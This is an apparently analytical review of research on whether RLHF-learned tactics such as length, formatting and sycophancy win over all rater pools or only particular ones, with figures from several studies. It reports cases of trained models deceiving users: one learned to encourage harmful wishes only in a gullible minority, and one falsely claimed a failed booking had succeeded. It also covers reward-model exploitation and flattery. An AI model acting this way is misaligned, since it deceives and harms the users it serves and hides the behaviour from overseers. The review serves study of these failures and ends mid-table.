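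In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either the majority verdict or every individual judgment. They then tested how the models scored contested pairs, using 500 new pairs from each dataset. One model, which predicted helpfulness from 1 to 5, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when no rater had opposed the majority's choice. The gap was still 1.34 when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 when most raters had called a tie. The Bradley–Terry models also scored contested pairs much like those raters agreed on, even after training on every judgment.

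A policy can therefore get nearly as much reward from an answer that splits the pool as from one that the whole pool prefers. This weakens the smoothing hypothesis, which assumes that the reward model gives divisive tactics a much smaller lead. Some of the effect is probably ordinary error, since the measure counts the lead of whichever answer the reward model favours, so error alone can put it above zero even for ties. Still, the text of the answers contains clues about disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores instead of a single number, the models got better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

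A tactic may also fit one reward model without fitting any group of people. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three people to estimate, for 150 pairs of answers, how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, then compared these estimates with the predictions of a popular open reward model. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. It was 0.73 on the four datasets that had supplied the model's training data and 0.38 on two others. The test was small, and guesses about ten imaginary people are a rough guide to real preferences. But the lower correlation on the other two datasets suggests that much of what a reward model learns is specific to its training set.

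In the illustration, such errors add another variance, M, to the denominator of both fractions. With M = 0.09, the share of the apparent effect that carries over from forty raters falls from 88% to 61% within the training pool and from 44% to 31% in a new pool. The transfer ratio stays at 50%. A developer who compared only the reward model's score with a new pool's reaction would therefore see 31% and could blame the change of pool for a loss that came partly from the reward model.

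### When the policy can tell who is judging

The argument so far assumes that the policy has no information about who will judge its answer. If the prompt contains clues about the rater, the policy can learn a different tactic for each kind of person, and averaging covers only the raters who give similar clues.

Suppose a tactic raises approval from 50% to 90% among 2% of raters and lowers it from 50% to 10% among the rest. Using it on everyone would cut average approval to about 12%, so training would suppress it. A policy that used it only on the susceptible 2% would raise the average to 50.8%. The overall gain is small, but the gain on prompts from the susceptible group is the full 40 points, and other raters never see the tactic, so they can't rate it down.

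Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on feedback from simulated users, mostly played by another copy of the same model. In each round, the model talked with the simulated users, who rated the conversations. A training method called Kahneman–Tversky optimisation then made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely.

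In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist, and some were tempted by violence, theft or drugs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the users' backgrounds, portraying "gameable" users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Gameable users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their harmful wishes. When only 2% of users were gameable, the policy still learned to encourage them while giving the rest appropriate advice, and the effect showed little sign of weakening at even smaller shares. The policy could learn this even if the backgrounds did not mention gullibility, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

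An average over all users would barely show this behaviour. After training with 2% gameable users, the policy scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Showing its answers to a new group of people would also reveal little unless the group included susceptible users and the prompts contained the same clues about them.

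The same method also produced a tactic that could work on almost anyone. In another setting, the chatbot's ticket-booking tool returned an error that users could not see, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues point out that this lack of information affects all users equally, unlike gullibility, which affects only some. Optimising for feedback can therefore produce both broad and narrow tactics, depending on which weaknesses the raters have and whether the policy can recognise them.

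The experiment shows that training can teach a model to find and exploit a small group of users, but not how often this would happen with real people. The simulated users followed instructions about what to reward, and their backgrounds may have made them easier to tell apart than real users are in conversation. Williams and colleagues did not test real users because repeated deployment would be costly and could raise ethical problems. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of people would reward such replies, which is plausible. A simulation cannot establish how large that minority is or how easily a model could recognise it.

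Williams and colleagues also concede to the smoothing hypothesis that paid raters usually judge answers to prompts someone else wrote. The policy then has no information about the raters, so it can learn only tactics that work on average across the pool. They make an exception for raters who talk to the model themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

PRISM gives some idea of how much such conversations might reveal. Its participants wrote their own prompts, and their backgrounds had a modest influence on the topics. Older people, for instance, asked more about elections and travel than younger people did, but 84% of the clusters of similar prompts came from a mix of people at least as diverse as a random draw would give. A single opening question therefore reveals little about its writer, though a long conversation or a record of earlier ones could reveal much more.

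### Where the two positions part

Both sides can accept the formulas above, and much of the dispute is about the size of G relative to S. If S is 0.09, the transfer ratio is 90% when the pool variance is 0.01 and 20% when it is 0.36. The small demographic differences favour the smoothing hypothesis, and the results from PRISM favour its rival. Similar people were not given different instructions or deadlines in any of these datasets, so the data provide little evidence about the features of a pool that a contractor controls. The ratio may also differ between tactics. Agreeing with someone might work in any country, while a fabricated citation might work only on people without the time or knowledge to check it.

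The two sides also have different training arrangements in mind. The case for smoothing is strongest when paid raters judge answers to other people's prompts, and much weaker when a company trains on its own users' reactions, because those users rate answers to their own prompts. Each hypothesis could therefore be right for different products.

Reward-model error complicates any test of whether tactics fool raters in general or only particular groups, because a tactic may exploit the reward model's errors without fooling people. Only a test on new raters from the training pool can show how much the tactic affects people.

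## Whether longer and more formatted answers win over all groups of raters

Length and formatting are the easiest learned tactics to study, because a program can count the words and bullet points in an answer. If the smoothing hypothesis is right, a policy that learned from one pool to write long answers with lists should gain about as much with other pools, for a transfer ratio close to 100%. The pool-specific hypothesis predicts a much lower ratio. For instance, raters with three minutes per answer might take length as a sign of thoroughness, while people who need the answer for their work might find it tiresome. Extra length might also raise only the reward model's score, without swaying people in any pool.

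### How a mild preference led to much longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the benefit of RLHF came from length. They trained a small open model on three sets of comparisons. The first came from WebGPT, an OpenAI project in which people compared answers to general questions. The second used votes on technical answers from the Stack Exchange websites, and the third, RLCD, used good and bad replies that a language model wrote on request. Training made the answers longer on all three sets, most of all on WebGPT, where the average rose from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words).

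Singhal and colleagues separated the effect of length from other changes by grouping answers into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward remained, so nearly all of it came from writing longer answers. On RLCD, 27% remained, and on Stack Exchange, where answers were already close to the maximum length before training, 53% did.

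They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for a policy trained with the ordinary reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. But the judges were *AlpacaFarm*'s simulated annotators, so the experiment does not show that people would have preferred the length-trained policy as often. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that the preferences of language-model judges do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

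Length alone was not enough to win over even these judges. Singhal and colleagues had the starting model write eight answers to each WebGPT question and kept the longest. These answers won only 48% of comparisons, although they averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the length-trained policy's answers. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetitive padding and led the policy to write more descriptive answers.

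Raters in the WebGPT data had only a mild preference for length, choosing the longer answer in 55.7% of comparisons. Yet when the reward model scored eight answers to the same prompt, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The comparisons it learned to predict most confidently were mostly ones the longer answer had won, and when it was confidently wrong, it overwhelmingly favoured the longer answer. Length seems to be an easy clue that the reward model relied on far more than the raters did.

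Very different groups of raters show a mild preference for longer answers. The longer answer won 59.6% of comparisons on Stack Exchange. It won 58% in a test set from Anthropic's crowdworkers, according to Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found that chosen answers were longer on average than rejected ones in all four datasets they compared. In votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, chosen answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160.

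This consistency is only weak evidence for the smoothing hypothesis. Each pool of raters judged different answers to different questions, and the longer answers may have won because they were better.

### Formatting preferences vary between reward models

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also found that both people and GPT-4 tended to choose answers with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, though GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. Only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links.

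To isolate each feature, the researchers removed it from answers that contained it and had GPT-4 and six open preference models compare the two versions, with 200 pairs per feature. GPT-4 favoured the version with emojis in 87% of pairs. Among the other six models, the figure ranged from 15% to 97%. Whether a policy learned to add emojis or leave them out would therefore depend on which of these models it was trained against, regardless of what people thought of emojis.

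A few comparisons can teach a reward model to prefer lists or bold text. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed every comparison with lists from a dataset, and a reward model trained on the rest chose the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added comparisons in which the version with a list always won. These made up 0.7% of the data, or at most about 500 comparisons, and raised the figure to 77.5%. The same amount of data favouring bold text raised the preference for it from 57.5% to 88%. Policies trained with such reward models used more lists and bold text.

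This weakens the smoothing hypothesis because the few raters who happen to see a rare kind of formatting can determine how the reward model scores it.

### Where reward models and people disagree

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between reward models and people. It studies five features, using 100 questions for each: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The vagueness questions were mostly ones that people had written about language-processing research, and the sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques.

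GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question, then rewrote it to add more of the feature, for example by making it longer while changing nothing else. It then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions and didn't use the original, because any rewriting might change an answer in unintended ways. Since both versions had been rewritten, they should differ mainly in the feature.

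Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs, because the questions required expert knowledge. Workers on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, judged the pairs for the other four features. The researchers then tested four reward models, all trained on a public collection of preference data called Skywork, and asked three commercial language models which answer was better.

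Across the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, on a scale from −1 to 1. These features therefore made the reward models more likely to choose an answer and people slightly less likely to.

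The averages don't show the large differences between features. The last column of the table is calculated from the agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report, and covers only pairs on which a majority of the judges agreed.

| Feature added | Reward models chose it | Human majority chose it | All three people agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | about the same | 42% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 16% |
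| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 32% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | 57% |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% | 22% |

People preferred lists, as the reward models did, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of these pairs. Much of this agreement arises because both generally favored lists. If people and reward models each independently chose the list 89.5% of the time, they would disagree on 2 × 0.895 × 0.105 ≈ 19% of pairs.

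The conflict exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. If the reward models and people had chosen independently at the rates in the table, the conflict for jargon would have been about 49%, so the reward models were no better than chance at recognising the few jargon-filled answers that people liked.

The reward models usually chose the longer version, while people usually chose the shorter one. People chose the longer version in 30 of 89 pairs (33.7%), with a margin of error of about ten points either way, which is still well below the models' 60.1%. Individual judges varied a good deal, though. All three agreed on only 16% of the length pairs. Three people tossing coins would agree 25% of the time, but the judges could also call a tie, which makes full agreement less likely.

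In the sycophancy test, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often, with a conflict rate of 40.6%, while the three commercial models chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. In this test, flattery would have helped a policy more with a commercial model as judge than with people. However, the people were reading answers to someone else's opinion, and they might have reacted differently to answers that agreed with their own.

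### Reward-model error or a difference between pools

Reward models could disagree with this panel either because they learned the preferences in their training data inaccurately or because the people who supplied those data had different preferences from the panel. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, and these provide some evidence about which explanation is right.

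Length and vagueness had much the same correlation with the chosen answer in the training data as on the panel, so the reward models' preference for long and vague answers seems to be mostly their own error. The cause is less clear for jargon. When only one of two answers in the training data contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time, while the panel's majority chose the answer with jargon in only 20.9% of pairs. The gap could come from a difference between the pools of raters or, as Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest, from jargon standing out more when two answers are otherwise alike.

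The Prolific workers were also a single, unusually careful pool. They lived in the United States or Britain, spoke fluent English, had approval rates of at least 99% and had passed a test for AI-related tasks. They earned the equivalent of $15 an hour, could judge at most three pairs per study and had to justify each choice in writing. Having to give a reason may well make people less likely to reward padding or jargon. The result shows that padding does not always win people over, but it does not show whether hurried raters paid by the task would have noticed it.

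Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models with extra comparisons in which the answer with the unwanted feature was always marked as worse. The models' average rate of disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. On length, the retrained models chose the longer version 15 percentage points less often, but their disagreement with people fell by only 3.4 points, which could be chance. Retraining brought the models closer to people's average preference without clearly making them better at predicting which longer answers people wanted.

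### When a longer answer is a better one

The panel preferred shorter answers, but the four large pools described earlier mildly preferred longer ones. One likely reason is that the panel saw the same answer with and without extra words, while in ordinary data the longer answer often contains more information.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested this distinction with GPT-4 as the judge. They had GPT-4 answer questions in several ways and compared each version with its ordinary answers. Repeating the same answer three times made it much longer but lowered its win rate below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. Answers won when the researchers asked for more detail and lost when they asked for brevity. An instruction to be detailed, relevant and logical raised the win rate from 50% to 70%.

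Longer answers therefore seem to have won mainly because they contained more information. Because GPT-4 was the judge, this is only indirect evidence about people. In one example from Hu and colleagues, a model was asked whether a tweet was offensive and wrote well over 500 words of analysis. GPT-4 chose this answer, but people chose a much shorter one.

Zhao and colleagues trained a small extra network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. The predicted score rose steeply with length for short answers, levelled off for longer ones and in some cases dipped slightly for very long ones. Ratings from a reader who values completeness up to a point would follow a similar curve, so the shape alone is not enough to tell a reasonable preference from an error.

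Raters who choose a longer answer for its extra information are expressing a taste rather than making an error, so this preference doesn't support either hypothesis, even if it appears in every pool of raters. The same is true of a preference for lists, which can make an answer easier to read.

### What Chatbot Arena reveals about its voters

The votes on Chatbot Arena come from a much larger pool than the Prolific panel. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a report by the organisation that ran the site, estimated how much length and formatting affected these votes. The method, called style control, adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

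$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \gamma z)}}$$

Here s is a model's strength, z is the normalised difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the effect of that difference. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the total, then normalised. Answers of 300 and 200 tokens give 0.2 before normalising. The full calculation has separate terms for length and for the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

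Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient (γ) of 0.249. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit advantage in length on the normalised scale would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. The coefficient for lists was only 0.031, which would raise the chance to about 51%. When LMSYS did not control for length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, which suggests that much of the apparent advantage of lists came from the greater length of the answers that used them.

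Controlling for style changed the ranking considerably. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, dropped from 6th place to 11th, and xAI's Grok-2-mini dropped from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, and a version of GPT-4o stayed first.

These figures are almost the reverse of the Prolific results, where people strongly favoured lists and tended to reject extra length. The difference between the pools may not explain this, because the two studies also compared different things. The Prolific workers saw two versions of one answer, whereas Arena voters saw answers by different models, which also differed in content. LMSYS notes that explaining the reasoning step by step can make an answer both longer and better. In that case, its estimate of the effect of length would include some of the benefit of better reasoning.

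Refusals could distort the estimate as well. Based on a reading of some of the votes, Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributes GPT-4o-mini's success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet both to its distinctive use of lists and line breaks and to Claude's refusing too many requests. Refusals are usually short, so votes against them would look like votes against short answers.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emojis and tone to the calculation. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them and voted for the answers that did.

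### The Llama 4 case

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", and the site's operators later said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model "to optimize for human preference" (both quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions.

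When the operators added the version Meta actually released, it ranked far lower. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a social media post that put it in 32nd place, and reports that the model placed below several older ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Length and formatting explain only part of this gap. With style control on, the experimental version dropped from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. It also lost ground when Arena added controls for sentiment and emojis. The rest of the gap could come from features that these methods do not measure, or the experimental version may have given better answers.

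The case shows that developers can tune a model to win many more votes from one pool of raters. Because the same pool judged both versions, it doesn't show whether the tuning was specific to Arena voters, though it is often cited as an example of fitting a model to the Arena. Finding out would require showing both versions to other people. If they also strongly preferred the experimental version, its appeal would be broad, whether or not its answers were better.

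### Experts and crowdworkers

Experts might pay less attention to length than crowdworkers, because they can judge the content directly. Wu and Aji could test this in *Style Over Substance*, where they had crowdworkers, experts and language models judge answers with deliberate flaws, such as factual errors, grammatical mistakes or excessive brevity. According to Zhang, Xiong and colleagues' summary, judges sometimes rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

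This is better evidence of error than a general preference for long answers, because length does not improve a false answer. But the overall result combines different kinds of judge, so it doesn't show whether experts penalised brevity less than crowdworkers did. In MultiPref, experts and crowdworkers judged the same pairs of ordinary answers, so it could be used for a larger comparison of the two groups.

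### What happens when developers penalise only length

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that if a reward model overvalues length, penalizing length can make a policy exploit something else instead. They trained a small Llama model against a recent reward model and subtracted a penalty proportional to the number of tokens in the answer. They used three penalty strengths, including zero, and repeated each training run four times.

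With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its stated confidence also predicted less well whether an answer was right. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the penalty had worked. Training without a penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes.

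Lamparth and colleagues explain this by noting that qualifying a statement takes extra words, so a penalty on length discourages qualifications. Reward models also tend to give confident answers higher scores. Length may be linked to sycophancy too. Eight models gave 14,375 answers to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A penalty on length could therefore encourage sycophancy, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

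The usual checks can miss this problem because they apply the corrected reward model to a fixed set of answers, while the trained policy writes new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on a fixed set can always distinguish removing a bias from shifting it elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Developers need to examine the trained policy's own answers and track several features at once. The paper surveys 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted.

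A substitute tactic may also work on different people from the original. The Prolific panel tended to reject padding, so a policy that padded its answers to raise its score from a reward model would have gained little with those raters. Unjustified confidence could be harder to resist, because a rater who does not know the answer cannot easily tell that the confidence is unjustified. This is a conjecture, since the training experiment measured accuracy and stated confidence, not people's reactions. If it is correct, penalising length could replace a tactic that mainly exploits the reward model with one that fools many groups of raters.

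## Whether sycophancy works on everyone or only on the person being agreed with

Unlike an answer's length, which is the same for every reader, its agreeableness depends on the reader's views. Suppose one user writes that offices are a waste of time, another writes that remote workers are lazy, and a sycophantic model tells both that they are right. Each user may like the reply to their own message and dislike the reply to the other's. In that case, the tactic of agreeing with the user would work on everyone, even though each reply works only on the person it addresses.

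The transfer ratio therefore depends on who asks the questions in the test. Suppose flattery raises approval by 20 percentage points when new users from the training pool discuss their own views with the model. If people from another pool read these conversations, the flattery might raise their approval by only 4 points, a ratio of 20%, and would look pool-specific. But if they discussed their own views with the model, flattery might raise their approval by 20 points too, a ratio of 100%.

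Current models adjust their agreement to the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each designed to draw unwarranted agreement with a particular invented user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user just before the message raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, while a profile of someone else changed it little. The rate rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) to 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A language model graded the replies, so these figures measure how the models behave, not whether people liked the replies.

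### Third parties judging sycophantic answers

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiments on why models flatter. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that Georgia grows more peaches than any other American state (California does). In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers compared a sycophantic reply, which argued that the user was right, with two corrections, one that only said the user was wrong and one that also explained why. The sycophantic replies were well written because the researchers generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

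The reward model used to train Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, scored the sycophantic reply higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest of eight groups of misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues also showed each sycophantic reply, paired with an explained correction, to five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers had no internet access and were not the users who had stated the misconceptions. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

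The crowdworkers who chose sycophantic replies had not written the claims those replies agreed with. Some were probably persuaded by a good argument for a false claim, which could happen to anyone who did not know the answer. Others may have shared the misconception, so the reply agreed with them too. The hardest group of misconceptions includes the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, which many people probably hold. Telling persuasion from shared belief would require asking raters what they believed before they read the replies.

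Sharma and colleagues also examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, in which crowdworkers had rated replies in their own conversations. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which agreed better with the user. A statistical model used these labels to predict the crowdworkers' choices and was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

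Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply raters preferred, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies, so a policy trained on these data is rewarded for both agreement and accuracy, and has to trade them off when the user is wrong.

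### When training increases sycophancy

In Sharma and colleagues' tests, optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake, but reinforcement learning made it more likely to repeat mistakes and to praise work the user liked.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation should increase sycophancy and when it should reduce it. Take a prompt in which the user holds a false view, and let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the view and 0 for one that corrects it. As before, ideal training reweights the starting model's answers exponentially, so that an answer with score r gets a weight w = e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the drift penalty. The share of agreeing answers after training is the average of A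 × w divided by the average of w. Subtracting the share before training gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(A, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w]}$$

The denominator is always positive, so sycophancy increases exactly when the covariance is positive, that is, when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than corrections.

Suppose the starting model agrees with the false view in 20% of its answers, and every answer that agrees scores 0.02 higher than a correction. With β = 0.02, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, which raises the share of answers that agree to 40%. If those answers scored 0.02 lower instead, the share would fall to about 8%. A model that started at only 1% would reach just 2.7% with the same 0.02 advantage, and one that never agreed would not change.

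A few extreme scores can change whether training increases or reduces sycophancy. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 1% score 3. With β = 1, agreeing answers have an average weight of 2.7 and corrections 1.2, so training increases sycophancy. With β = 0.2, the averages are 148 and about 33,000, so training nearly eliminates it. The same formula covers best-of-n sampling if U^(n−1) replaces w, where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given answer.

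The next step links the scores to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can directly reveal whether raters favour agreement, so Shapira and colleagues define a bias statistic on these mixed pairs. For the Bradley–Terry formula, it is

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

where y₁ is an agreeing answer, y₀ is a correction, and P is the probability that someone from the rater population prefers y₁. If the formula describes the raters exactly and there is unlimited data, B equals the average difference in score between agreeing answers and corrections. When B is positive, a small amount of optimisation increases sycophancy on that prompt.

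B averages log-odds, so it can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose agreeing answers have a 60% chance of winning in nine out of ten mixed pairs and a 1% chance in the tenth. They win 54% of comparisons overall, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09. A few agreeing answers that nearly everyone rejects can therefore outweigh many that raters mildly prefer.

The bias B can also be positive for users on both sides of a dispute. Averaging over raters with opposite opinions won't remove it, because the reward model's input includes the user's message as well as the answer, so the model can learn to favour agreement whichever side the user takes. The smoothing hypothesis would then hold for the rule "agree with the user", but not for any particular opinion.

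Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As the theory predicts, when n increased in best-of-n sampling, the policy agreed with the user more often on these prompts and less often on the others.

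This experiment supports the claim that optimisation amplifies whatever bias the scores contain. It can't show where the bias came from, because reward models did all the scoring. Shapira and colleagues regard sycophancy as a feature of human preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling, but errors in the reward models could produce the same pattern.

They also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of every answer that endorses a user's false view. In the example where agreeing answers score 0.02 higher, the penalty is 0.02. They did not train a model this way. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, because a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a false view through what it leaves out.

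### Does it matter whether raters wrote the prompt?

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may like a reply that supports the user or spares the user's feelings, even if she does not share the user's view. Or she may like a reply because it matches her own belief, which they call self-agreement. A supportive tone could appeal to people other than the user, but self-agreement works only on people who already share the user's belief.

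They conjecture that self-agreement makes ratings more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, a setup they call author-coupled labelling. They did not test this conjecture.

Suppose raters who hold a certain misconception choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. If users rate replies to their own messages, nearly everyone rating replies to a message that states the misconception will hold it. The reward model would then score agreement about ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 higher than correction. If independent raters judged the same conversations and 20% of them held the misconception, they would choose the agreeing answer 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40% of the time, and the reward model would score it about 0.41 lower than correction. A policy trained on the users' ratings would therefore learn to confirm the misconception,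 while one trained on the independent ratings would learn to correct it.

In this example, the same people could serve as users one day and as independent raters the next. The two pools differ in the raters' role, so a comparison of countries or age groups would miss the difference. If the conjecture is right, a developer could detect much of a model's sycophancy by showing its conversations to third parties, even if the sycophancy worked on almost every user.

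### People judging advice about their own conflicts

Most people who ask for personal advice have a stake in the answer, so such advice is a natural place to look for a preference for being agreed with. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on advice about conflicts with other people. *Science* published the study in 2026, but the figures here come from the October 2025 preprint.

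The researchers first measured how often models side with the user. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer of every post. Eleven AI models still said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases on average.

In the first experiment, 804 people each read a dispute of this kind and then a reply that either sided with the writer or agreed with the Reddit verdict. They answered the questions from the writer's point of view. In the second, 800 people discussed a past conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. The table shows the estimated effect of sycophancy in each experiment, on scales from 1 to 7.

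| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far the user was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.46 |

Participants in both experiments rated the sycophantic replies about 9% better. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. In the first experiment, the replies shifted participants away from a verdict that many independent readers had reached, which is some evidence that the replies misled them. It is harder to show that people were misled about their own conflicts, because no independent readers had judged those.

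Cheng and colleagues found that accounting for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI made a negligible difference to the effect of sycophancy, and they conclude that anyone can be susceptible. This supports the view that agreeing with the user works on a wide range of people, at least when they are the ones being agreed with.

The results do not, however, show that a personal stake makes flattery more appealing. Flattery's effect on rated quality was no larger for people's own conflicts than for imagined ones, but the margins of error overlap (0.27 to 0.66 for own conflicts and 0.30 to 0.97 for imagined ones), so the true difference could go either way. Its effect on how right people felt was half as large for their own conflicts as for imagined ones, perhaps because they had already made up their minds about events they had lived through, or because the conversations varied more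 than a single prepared reply.

The first experiment also only approximates third-party rating, because participants had to imagine being the user. Imagining this may be enough to make someone enjoy the agreement. If so, a developer who tells paid raters to put themselves in the user's place could get ratings much like those of real users, and lose the advantage of independent judgment.

Outside raters responded less favorably to agreement. The Prolific workers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose the more sycophantic of two rewrites only about half the time, and Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers usually preferred an explained correction. This contrast fits the conjecture, but these raters also saw two replies side by side, so they could notice the weakness of a flattering reply by comparing it with a candid one. Cheng and colleagues' participants saw only one kind of reply. The topics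 differed too, since a fact can settle a misconception about peaches, but blame for a quarrel is partly a matter of judgment.

A cleaner test would have users and third parties rate the same replies to the same messages in the same format.

### Users' votes and paid raters' choices

Large preference datasets allow another comparison because some contain users' ratings of their own conversations and others contain more detached judgments. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to score how far replies agreed with the user in Anthropic's crowdworker data, votes from Chatbot Arena, and the five-country Community Alignment data. Scores ranged from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit endorsement).

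The second column of the table shows the percentage of pairs in which the more agreeable reply was preferred minus the percentage in which the less agreeable one was, in percentage points. The third column uses the same figures but leaves out pairs whose replies were equally agreeable. The last column covers only moral or interpersonal claims on which the user was wrong.

| Dataset | Lead of the more agreeable reply | Its win rate, ties excluded | Lead when the user was wrong on a moral or interpersonal matter |
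|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 10.6 | 59% | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 8.6 | 59% | 23.4 |
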